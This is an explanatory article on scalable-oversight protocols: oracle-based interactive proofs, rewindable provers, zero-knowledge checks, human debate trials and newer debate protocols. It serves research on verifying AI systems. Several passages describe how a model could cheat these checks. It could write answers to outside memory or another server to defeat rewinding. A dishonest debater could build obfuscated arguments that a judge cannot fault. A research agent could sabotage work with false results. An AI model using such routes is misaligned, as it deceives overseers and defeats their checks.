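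For a small example, let O(x, y) = x + y − xy modulo 101, and suppose the computation queries O at (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we number these queries 0 and 1, G(z) = (z, z) passes through both points, and the honest F is 2z − z². A cheating prover who claims that O(0, 0) = 1 must commit to a different polynomial of degree at most two, such as the constant 1. This equals 2z − z² only at z = 1, so 100 of the 101 possible challenges reveal the false claim. At z = 5, for instance, the oracle returns 86 instead of 1.

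With S questions and an oracle of degree d, a false F can pass on at most S × d challenges. For a million questions, degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, the chance that a false F passes is below one in 10³⁰. The commitments rely on the hardness of the short integer solution problem on lattices, so the protocol is sound only against polynomial-time cheaters.

As with sum-check, the judge usually queries a point that matches no real contract, such as (5, 5), so a lawyer can't serve as the oracle. The honest prover also needs up to S × d oracle answers to construct F, many of them at such points.

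### Restoring the prover to a saved state

Developers control the machines their models run on, so they can save a model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question. The restored model retains nothing of the first exchange. Guan and colleagues define a rewindable interactive proof as one in which the judge may rewind the prover in this way at any point. Formally, the prover is a function from a sequence of the judge's messages to a reply, and the judge may evaluate it on any sequence.

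Rewinding one prover can replace isolating several. Any protocol for isolated provers can be converted into a rewinding protocol with the same chance of error, since the judge can restore the model before it plays each new prover. The reverse conversion is also possible, but it greatly weakens the guarantee against error. In Guan and colleagues' version, a second prover cross-checks one randomly chosen answer from the first. If the rewinding protocol asks 100 questions and accepts a false claim at most a third of the time, their bound guarantees only that the two-prover version accepts one at most 99.3% of the time.

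The guarantee fails if the model can store information that the judge doesn't restore. Suppose the model falsely claims that three points, each linked to the other two, can be coloured red and blue so that linked points always differ. The judge picks a link, asks for the colour of one end, restores the model to its saved state and asks for the colour of the other end. Without outside memory, the model's answers amount to a fixed colouring, which fails on at least one of the three links. But if the model can write its first answer to a file, it can read the file after being restored, give the opposite colour and pass every time. Sending the answer to another server would work just as well. The saved state must also include any random numbers that the model is going to use.

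For robust computations, Guan and colleagues combine rewinding with spot checks. The prover encodes its full record, including the claimed oracle answers, with an error-correcting code, so the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. It keeps the encoding on its own machine. To read each symbol, the judge restores the prover to the moment when the encoding became fixed. This saved state replaces the hash root in Kilian's protocol. The judge checks that the encoding is close to that of a valid record, then samples (log 6)/ε of the claimed answers (180 for ε = 1%) and compares them with the oracle's.

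Their theorem covers a computation of S gates with n input bits and m output bits. The judge's program first reads a description of the computation, which takes time roughly proportional to S, and can reuse this work for later inputs. For each input, its remaining running time grows only with n + m + 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and it makes on the order of 1/ε oracle queries. The honest prover's running time is proportional to S, plus a term that grows roughly with 1/ε. A false claim passes with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power, and 13 repetitions reduce this to less than one in a million.

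The protocol uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is bringing hardness assumptions under closer scrutiny. They cite the AI-generated work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a preprint that, assuming those results, derives a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm. Much current encryption relies on that problem being hard.

### Seventy-six queries instead of 67 million

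Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, using the judge from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. This judge is a small classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels of an image, and it is right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation runs the judge on many random views of one image and outputs whether a majority of the predictions match a proposed digit. The tests used 50 images and between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) views.

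The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size, and at most 80. At the largest size, the computation itself makes 840,000 times as many. The chance of accepting a false claim was at most 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views, and at 2²⁶ views it took 2 milliseconds instead of 16. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the larger sizes.

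This small number of queries was enough because the votes were lopsided. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, partly because Guan and colleagues had selected images with a robustness of at least 1/8 at the smallest size. At 1% robustness, the same certainty would take about 2,800 queries. They also point out that a judge could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol is needed only when the computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment didn't test such a case.

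A second test compared rewinding with Flock, a state-of-the-art cryptographic proof system, on evaluations of an ordinary hash function without an oracle. The rewinding prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest instance. It doesn't have to hash its proof or encode all of it in advance. It can also use weaker security settings, because a cheater gets only one attempt in front of the verifier, whereas a cheater against Flock can retry in private until it gets challenges that suit it. These times exclude saving and restoring the prover. The protocol restores the prover before every query, which for a large model means copying its state each time.

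### Private data and signed answers

Some provers hold data that the judge must not see. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that has designed a drug. A possible business partner wants evidence that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. A zero-knowledge protocol would convince the partner while revealing only that the claim is true. Spot checks can't keep the structure secret, because the partner has to know it to ask the laboratory about the molecule.

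Chiesa and colleagues prove that no protocol can do this for every computation that consults an oracle, even if the judge can run for as long as the computation itself and all cheating provers are limited to polynomial time. For example, a table could have a row for each of 2ᵐ possible molecules and a column for each of m tests, with a random oracle filling every cell with 0 for a pass or 1 for a fail. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and its secret is the label of that row. The claim is false for about 37% of random tables.

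A cheating prover can pick a row at random, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise follow the honest prover's instructions. Compare this conversation with an honest one in which that row does contain only zeros. The prover sends the same messages in both, and the tables differ only in that row. The judge should reject in the first conversation and accept in the second, but it can tell them apart only by looking up a cell in that row. To do that, it must name the row, which is the secret. An honest judge therefore usually learns the secret, which it could almost never have found by searching 2ᵐ rows. If the judge's rates of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting are each at most 1%, Chiesa and colleagues' bound implies that it can recover the secret in at least 34% of trials with random tables.

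Adding an opponent doesn't make checking private. If Bob knows the secret too, a dishonest Bob can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge together can act as the judge of a single-prover protocol. A debate that hid the secret from both would then give a private single-prover protocol, which the theorem rules out. A second prover can still make checking efficient for an arbitrary oracle.

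Digital signatures remove the obstacle. If the laboratory signs each result together with the question it answers, anyone with the laboratory's public key can confirm that the result is genuine without asking about the molecule again. Handing over the signed record would reveal the structure, so the prover instead proves in zero knowledge that it holds a record in which every signature is valid and the computation accepts. This statement involves only ordinary computation, with no oracle calls, so standard cryptographic methods can prove it if collision-resistant hash functions exist.

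The resulting protocol is succinct as well as private, and it works for fragile computations. The judge queries the oracle only to obtain the public key. But everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers, guard the signing key and keep the questions secret, since the signer sees them all.

Signatures save time for the judge but not for the lawyer. For a contract of 10,000 passages, the honest prover needs 10,000 opinions signed by the lawyer, and can't substitute accurate predictions of what she would say. The method suits laboratories and databases better, because they can answer many questions easily or have to run the tests anyway.

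### Comparing the assumptions

The table applies each assumption to a check of 10,000 passages, assuming the lawyer answers consistently. The two figures of about 300 are for 1% robustness and a 95% chance of sampling a false answer.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Oracle answers needed | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest opponent | Another model finds the false step and reports it | 1 | Both models lie, or the honest one misses the flaw |
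| Robustness | No small set of answers decides the verdict | About 300 | A borderline case |
| Structure | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the judge can query anywhere | 1, probably not about a real passage | Judgement that fits no such polynomial |
| Rewinding, with robustness | The judge can restore everything the model remembers | About 300 | Outside memory, or a borderline case |
| Signer | Every signed answer is genuine | 10,000, all signed | A stolen key or a dishonest signer |

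Rewinding and signing are the easiest assumptions to verify in advance, because they concern machines and institutions. Engineers can cut a model off from outside storage, and auditors can inspect how a laboratory guards its key. Robustness depends on the task. Guan and colleagues could calculate it exactly for the digit votes, but they needed all the oracle's answers, which the judge is trying to avoid collecting. There is no comparable way to check that a debater will be honest and skilled enough when it matters.

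Even so, the honest opponent is hard to replace in the case that worries overseers most, a long document with one harmful passage. The verdict then depends on a single answer, so the computation isn't robust, and rewinding doesn't change that. Algebraic proof methods that need the computation written as a polynomial don't apply either, because human judgement isn't available in that form. The remaining options are for the signer to read all 10,000 passages or for an opponent to point to the harmful one.

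All five approaches also need written instructions for the task, detailed enough to specify which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any similar protocol could work when the judge has no such instructions, for example when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves.

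## Trials with human debaters and the flaw nobody can find

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people to see whether an honest debater can find an opponent's false step in practice. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument that the honest debater knows is wrong, even though the honest debater cannot point to a particular step that is false.

### Physics puzzles and lay judges

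Barnes and colleagues ran the first trials in the second half of 2019. Researchers and contractors who understood the subject played the debaters, standing in for capable AI systems. One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a wrong answer. A judge who didn't know the subject had to pick the right answer. The team wanted judges to succeed more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

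The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers looked for puzzles that experts could answer reliably and that attentive judges often got wrong. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed the answer but none of the debaters could explain it.

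At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines, their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush. Even very able and motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The researchers therefore gave up the statistical comparison and began debating among themselves, looking for failures and changing the rules whenever they found one.

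### How the rules changed

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or steer the discussion elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues responded with a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, within 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. The next round is about one disputed objection, and the winner of the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

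This structure made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a puzzle about an iceberg containing air, the liar argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and air together do not. The liar could switch between the two meanings depending on which claim the honest debater attacked. The remedy was cross-examination, which means questioning a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, but nobody can copy a human. The researchers instead let debaters go back and replay the debate after a surprising answer, or brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

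Later trials exposed more problems. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a post from December 2020, list them with the rules they added.

| What went wrong | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| The liar's claims were all true but together gave a false impression | Each round includes the question of which answer its claims support |
| Debaters disputed whether a loosely worded claim counted as true | The judge picks the better of two answers instead of calling a claim true or false |
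| The liar kept returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a few points |
| The honest debater knew that two claims couldn't both be true, but not which was false | Debaters state the probability of one claim on the assumption that the other is true |
| The wording of a puzzle had several reasonable readings | Someone who hasn't seen the debate answers questions about the wording |
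| Paid judges were careless | Judges first pass a test of attention and reasoning |

Probabilities also required a new scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a logarithmic score, under which the liar gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average, the honest debater leads by about 0.09 points.

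Trials of this kind can show that a set of rules fails, because one dishonest strategy that keeps working is enough. They can't show how often debate would fail in general, or whether more skilful honest debaters would have won. The participants were a small group arguing about similar puzzles, and they kept changing the rules. Confirming a success would also have taken many debates, since a judge who is right only 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 28 verdicts right in a row. Barnes and colleagues also recognised that rules that work for people might fail for debaters with superhuman skill.

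### One false step in a hundred

In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about two pipes squirting water. She was confident that without friction both would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing water has lower pressure, seemed to show that one would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't identify the flaw.

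Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong, and the argument is too large to search for the error.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and exactly one is false. Bob has a week, which is only enough time to check one step. He has good independent reasons to reject the conclusion, so he knows that one of the steps is false, but he has only a 1% chance of picking it. If the step he picks decides the debate, Alice wins 99 times out of 100.

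The judge can't simply side with whoever doubts a long argument, because a liar can also doubt a sound one. If all 100 steps were true, a dishonest Bob could still insist that one was false and that he couldn't tell which. The judge would hear the same exchange. Suppose the judge initially considers the two situations equally likely and finds no error in ten randomly chosen steps. The probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to

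0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%.

After 50 steps without an error, it is still 33%.

Alice can construct such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false. She then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. She can defend each claim the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After seven rounds of splitting, she has 128 claims, exactly one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

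Outside formal logic, Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. She assumes the subclaim, uses it to support her answer, and repeats. She ends up either defending something true or holding a set of false assumptions that make her answer easy to argue for.

The standard mathematical example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. A liar can claim both that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could find the factors.

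Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the fast test. They had no such answer for physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for all the puzzles they were studying and saw no way to distinguish them from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. Two had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim to side with the honest debater.

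A reader suggested debating whether the liar's argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and sensing that one approach gets messy. A debater can't easily justify that sense to a lay judge step by step.

### What optimal play hides

Under optimal play, Bob knows which of the 100 steps is false, names it and wins. The theorems on PSPACE and NEXP assume optimal play, so the problem doesn't arise in them. We can adapt an example from Barnes and colleagues to show how limited debaters change the outcome of the prime-counting debate. Suppose that Alice and Bob know how many primes lie in a long range, but can count primes exactly only in much shorter ranges and have to estimate for ranges of intermediate length. They must halve the long range ten times to reach one short enough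 to count.

Alice claims eight primes too many. At each split, she takes her honest estimates for the two halves and adjusts both equally so that they add up to her claim. With unlimited computing power, Bob would always pick a half whose count was too high, but with limited power he sees two plausible figures and has to guess. If the estimates are good, only about eight of the 1,024 shortest ranges have a wrong count, so he reaches one of them by guessing less than 1% of the time.

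Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only what the honest debater has enough computing power to verify, which limits debate to MA. A reader proposed that each debater write out a full argument in advance for the other to search. This works only if the argument is short enough to write out.

Two kinds of argument remain trustworthy: those small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, and those robust enough that a false conclusion would require many flaws. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

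### Human judgement and machine intuition as two oracles

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring the honest debater to work through the whole computation in steps a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers debate without that requirement. A language model may have learned a quick way to reach an answer, but a version of the computation that a human could follow may be as long as the model's entire training data.

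The formal model has two oracles. O represents human judgement, and D represents the intuition that Alice and Bob share. Each can answer yes, no or "I don't know". D matches every yes or no from O, and also answers yes or no to some questions where O answers "I don't know". A program can justify any answer from D through steps that a human could judge, but the justification may be long.

Suppose a computation consults D 1,000 times, and justifying each answer takes 1,000 steps. The full human-readable version has a million steps. A recursive debate seems to avoid most of this work:

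1. Alice writes out the computation, including D's 1,000 answers.
2. Bob points to an answer he disputes.
3. Alice writes out the 1,000-step justification for that answer.
4. Bob points to a false step, and the judge checks it with at most one question to O.

Alice writes about 2,000 steps instead of a million. But suppose D returns "I don't know" for all 1,000 questions. Alice can write yes or no for each and get exactly one wrong. Bob consults the same D, so he can't tell which answer is wrong. To be sure of finding the error, he has to work through all 1,000 justifications, which takes the full million steps.

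One possible remedy is for Bob to test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the factoring example, he multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. He knows the answer, so he can expose a false one. This works only if Bob can create questions whose hidden answers he knows, and if Alice cannot tell these questions from the real ones.

Some questions don't allow this. Suppose the task is to find a string w that, hashed together with a given string x, produces a fixed result such as all zeros. With a good hash function, Bob can't find any suitable pair of x and w. If the required result can vary between questions, he can choose x and w first, hash them, and ask Alice to find a w that gives that result with x. A reader pointed out that Alice's copy could also answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only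 if Bob's question were about as hard as the original, and that there was no useful way yet to state that condition formally.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol, developed with Georgios Piliouras, in which Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the flaw.

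1. Alice answers the original yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The question becomes the current claim.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims, with a rule for combining their answers.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
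4. The judge's program works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she wins points from Bob in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the end, a human judges the current claim directly. The same scoring applies, with the human's verdict in place of the implied probability.

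Alice also receives an opening reward if her answer matches a random draw that comes up yes with Bob's first probability. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round.

This factor ρ measures how sensitive Alice's argument is to wrong answers on its subclaims. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the combined verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

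Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug and the verdict follows the majority. At least 17 of the supporting studies must be wrong to reverse the verdict. If we pick those 17 at random, each of the 66 is wrong with probability 17/66, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one error reverses the verdict and ρ is 50. For an argument of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100.

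### One round with numbers

Suppose the claim is that a drug speeds recovery. The verdict follows the majority of three trials, and all three do support the claim. Two errors are needed to reverse the verdict, so ρ is 1.5. If the stake is 1 point in this round, it is 1.5 in the next, and the opening reward was 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Bob has dishonestly given the claim a probability of 20%, and Alice says this is too low.

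Bob can now tell the truth about the three trials. His new estimates imply a probability of 100% for the claim, 80 percentage points above his earlier figure, so he loses 0.8 points.

Bob can also try to stay consistent. His best method is to say there is an 80% chance that two of the trials, picked at random, are unsupportive. This gives each trial a 47% chance of supporting the drug and still implies 20% for the claim, so he loses nothing in this round. But if Alice picks any trial and the human confirms that it supports the drug, Bob is wrong by 53 percentage points with 1.5 points at stake, and he again loses 0.8. His low first estimate reduced Alice's opening reward by only about 0.53 on average, so he loses more by lying than he saves.

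Now suppose Alice is the liar, and her 100 steps are arranged in ten groups of ten. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each group 90%. When Alice picks a group, he gives each of its steps 99%. These probabilities are consistent with exactly one false step in an unknown place. If Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she wins 0.01 points if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Since the step has a 1% chance of being false, she gains nothing on average, and Bob avoids losing without locating the flaw.

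This depends on Alice not knowing where the flaw is either. If she did, she could pick the false step, say that 99% was too high, and win 0.99 points for exposing her own lie. When a reader raised this, Irving replied that the theory assumes Alice and Bob have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails.

### The theorem and Bob's workload

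Suppose the debate goes through d levels of subclaims and the stake in the last round is 1 point. If Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument and all her breakdowns are ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average by being honest, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. These conditions may fail on a small fraction of questions.

Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average score over all questions to

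(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Bob can make η smaller by doing more work. Suppose η is as small as ε/ρ^(d+1), and Alice's arguments meet the two conditions on all but that fraction of questions. Then if training finds Alice's best strategy against a Bob who always responds as well as he can, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other responds.

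With q subclaims per level and questions of n bits, the bound on the size of the circuit Bob needs is proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where each gate may consult Alice's model. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers, so q must be small. Take three subclaims per level, five levels, ρ = 1.5, a question of 10,000 bits and ε = 1%, which guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions. The formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁴ gates, before any constant factor. The whole tree has only 243 claims at the bottom. As the tree gets deeper, the dominant part of this bound grows by a factor of ρ² per level and the tree by a factor of q, so the bound implies a saving in computation only for deep trees with ρ² smaller than q. Human effort falls sooner, because each debate needs one human verdict and training needs on the order of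 ρ^d debates, or about eight here, to get a useful signal.

The proof shows that Bob's strategy exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find it. It begins with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test based on Alice's model can distinguish his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test works, so Alice can't profit from predicting his errors. But every adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has during training, so training would have to find a comparable strategy without them.

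### What stability excludes

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol still doesn't reward her for lying, but she may be unable to win with the truth. They prove, using majority votes to correct errors, that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the claims that humans judge. It is an open question whether most questions have such evidence, and whether a human judge can tell that several pieces of evidence are independent. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may benefit from lying on a particular one.

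In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the formal work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for breaking questions down recursively. She pointed out that stability rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof whose steps must all be correct. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

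The 100-step argument illustrates her objection. Suppose all the steps are true, Alice is honest and the stakes grow fourfold each round. Bob can give the same estimates as before: 0 for the conclusion, 90% for each group and 99% for each step. These estimates are consistent, so he loses nothing until the human confirms a step, when he loses 0.01 points. But his false first estimate has deprived Alice of an opening reward of 1/64, or about 0.016 points, so he is better off lying. Making the stakes grow tenfold each round would fix this, but there would then be no saving over checking each of the 100 steps.

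Jacob Pfau asked why this was not a substantial advance, since obfuscation now threatens only Alice's ability to win with the truth. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way, because a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The protocol improves on that by giving limited debaters a reason not to lie while still letting Alice win with a stable argument. But it doesn't solve the original problem of distinguishing a long, sound proof from a long, flawed one.

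Barnes saw two remaining sources of hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her own trials had plausibly used the wrong tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translations, which may translate a sentence correctly without being able to give a short argument for its translation. The second was a protocol that could detect when debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, whereas nobody can tell quickly which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. Irving agreed and added that later oversight experiments had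 been too underpowered to detect the problem.

### Making sensitive arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. If Bob shows that the verdict is too sensitive to errors in those answers, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim to debate next, and the process repeats until a human can judge a subclaim directly.

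Sensitivity here means fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries a computation needs. It is equivalent to the ρ in the stability condition. Calculating ρ also gives the probability with which Bob should pick each subclaim. If Alice's claim is false and Bob uses these probabilities, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim that she answered falsely.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a majority of 99 studies support a drug, and says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a 26% chance of picking a false one at random. With three levels of 99 subclaims each and ρ at most 4, he reaches a false claim at the bottom in at least one of every 64 debates on average. Running 191 debates gives him a 95% chance of exposing the lie, even though the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice says that only 50 of the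 99 studies support the drug, a single false claim among them could reverse the verdict, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

Bob no longer needs to estimate probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

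The obfuscated argument of 100 steps now loses immediately, but so does a sound proof of 100 steps. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural when each step depends on human judgement, because people should distrust a conclusion that a single misjudgement could reverse. The restriction is reasonable for a review of scientific studies, where evidence can accumulate from many sources. It is less helpful for mathematics, although debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the rest.

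Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better unless it uses some structure in human judgement, rather than treating it as a black box. If the best way of breaking down a particular question has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a false subclaim with reasonable probability takes at least on the order of ρ^d queries. This bound applies to that particular question, not just to the worst question of its kind.

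## Do the theorems describe real judges and trained models?

Most of the guarantees so far concern the best strategy in a game. Developers get whatever strategy training finds, and they must rely on judges who tire, misread and change their minds. Commenters on Hubinger's 2020 ranking of proposals by complexity class argued about how useful the theorems are under those conditions.

### Optimal play on a physical computer

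One commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that plays debate or related games optimally, because optimal play would solve problems outside P and nobody can build a machine that does that. The existing safety arguments are about optimal play, so on this reasoning they don't establish that any system people train is safe.

Taken literally, the opening premise is false, because any laptop can solve small instances of problems outside P. The commenter explained that "can" meant "can in practice". The argument supports only the conclusion that no machine plays optimally on inputs of every size, since programs do play small games such as noughts and crosses perfectly. But people need help with the large cases, and the objection holds for those.

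Nearly optimal play may not be enough either. In the prime-counting debate, suppose Alice puts her lie in only one half at each of 100 splits, and Bob picks that half 99% of the time. He then follows the lie to the end in 37% of debates.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that P only stands in for what a human can do. On that reading, the premise becomes that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. Shah also denied that people can solve everything in P, since their limits on time and memory don't grow with the problem. Another commenter pointed out that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing how to solve it. For example, reading a number, ignoring it and printing a proof of Fermat's last theorem takes constant time, because the program can have the proof written into it.

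Shah's reply answers the objection, but if P is only a stand-in for human ability, a proof that debate reaches PSPACE doesn't identify any particular set of questions that a real judge can settle. It only describes how two opponents can help a weak judge.

Shah still thought the proofs were a worthwhile check. He compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. Such a proof made him trust the algorithm more, even though real conditions are never ideal. He found the proof for debate more persuasive than Hubinger's proofs. In the debate proof, the players narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also why people hope debate will reward honesty in practice. Hubinger's proofs have the human simulate a Turing machine, and Shah didn't expect any of the proposals to work that way.

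The check is useful for ruling out proposals, because better training won't fix a protocol that gives wrong answers even under perfect play. Passing the check is weaker evidence that a protocol will work in practice. Cross-examination had already passed when Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which defeat debaters with limited computing power.

Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal play don't automatically carry over to trained models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals, because researchers could look for guarantees that hold when play isn't optimal. Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate have since made some progress towards such guarantees by limiting the computing power an honest debater needs, though neither comes with a proof that training will find the honest strategy.

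Irving gives a different reason to care about the classes. He argues that because people are unreliable, a scheme that reaches a higher class should, all else being equal, give them more help in noticing problems. Keeping all else equal is hard. Moving from debate to cross-examination raises the class, but it also requires Bob to know how Alice's copies would answer and may make training less stable.

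Irving also describes a kind of human error that the model leaves out. A losing debater may try a risky lie in the hope that the judge believes it. A human judge might, but the model's judge is a deterministic program that gives the same verdict every time, so the model can't represent this gamble. Irving suggests that games with more than two players might discourage such gambles, and that comparing them with debate would need a new formal model. For now, ranking schemes by complexity class can't show which ones cope better with human error, although that is the property his argument needs.

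### From a theorem to a deployed system

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving set out what a developer would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the argument rests on four claims:

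1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Good performance in the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems mainly address the link between good play and honesty, and they support it only if the judge behaves as the model assumes. The agent will play well only if training explores enough strategies to find the good ones. In the sketch, the company continues training the agent on new work after deployment to keep it honest.

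Anyone relying on these guarantees has to tolerate some errors. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate with ε = 1%, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly, which still allows almost 50 wrong answers in every thousand. A company that repeats its important experiments could accept that error rate, unless a single false result might cause a disaster.

The experiments below test whether debaters learn to argue well and whether good arguing helps a judge reach the truth. None of them studied a model in deployment.

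### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran an early experiment in 2018 with untrained debaters. The judge was the small image classifier that later served as the oracle in the rewinding experiment. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit that the judge couldn't see. One named the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, which they couldn't falsify, until the judge had seen four or six. The judge then scored both digits, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

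The debaters choose their pixels by tree search. Before each move, they simulate 10,000 continuations and use the judge to evaluate the outcomes. In one version, the liar must name a false digit at the start and keep to it. In the other, the liar wins if the judge chooses any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, lie can change | Honest wins, lie fixed at the start |
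|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped the judge a great deal, especially when the liar had to commit to one lie. The figures in the last column come from a demanding test, because the honest debater got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies about it.

Although the search came close to optimal play, with six pixels and a fixed lie, some lie still beat the truth for about one image in nine. Most of the successful lies were that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so even an honest debater who played well couldn't correct the judge's mistake by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

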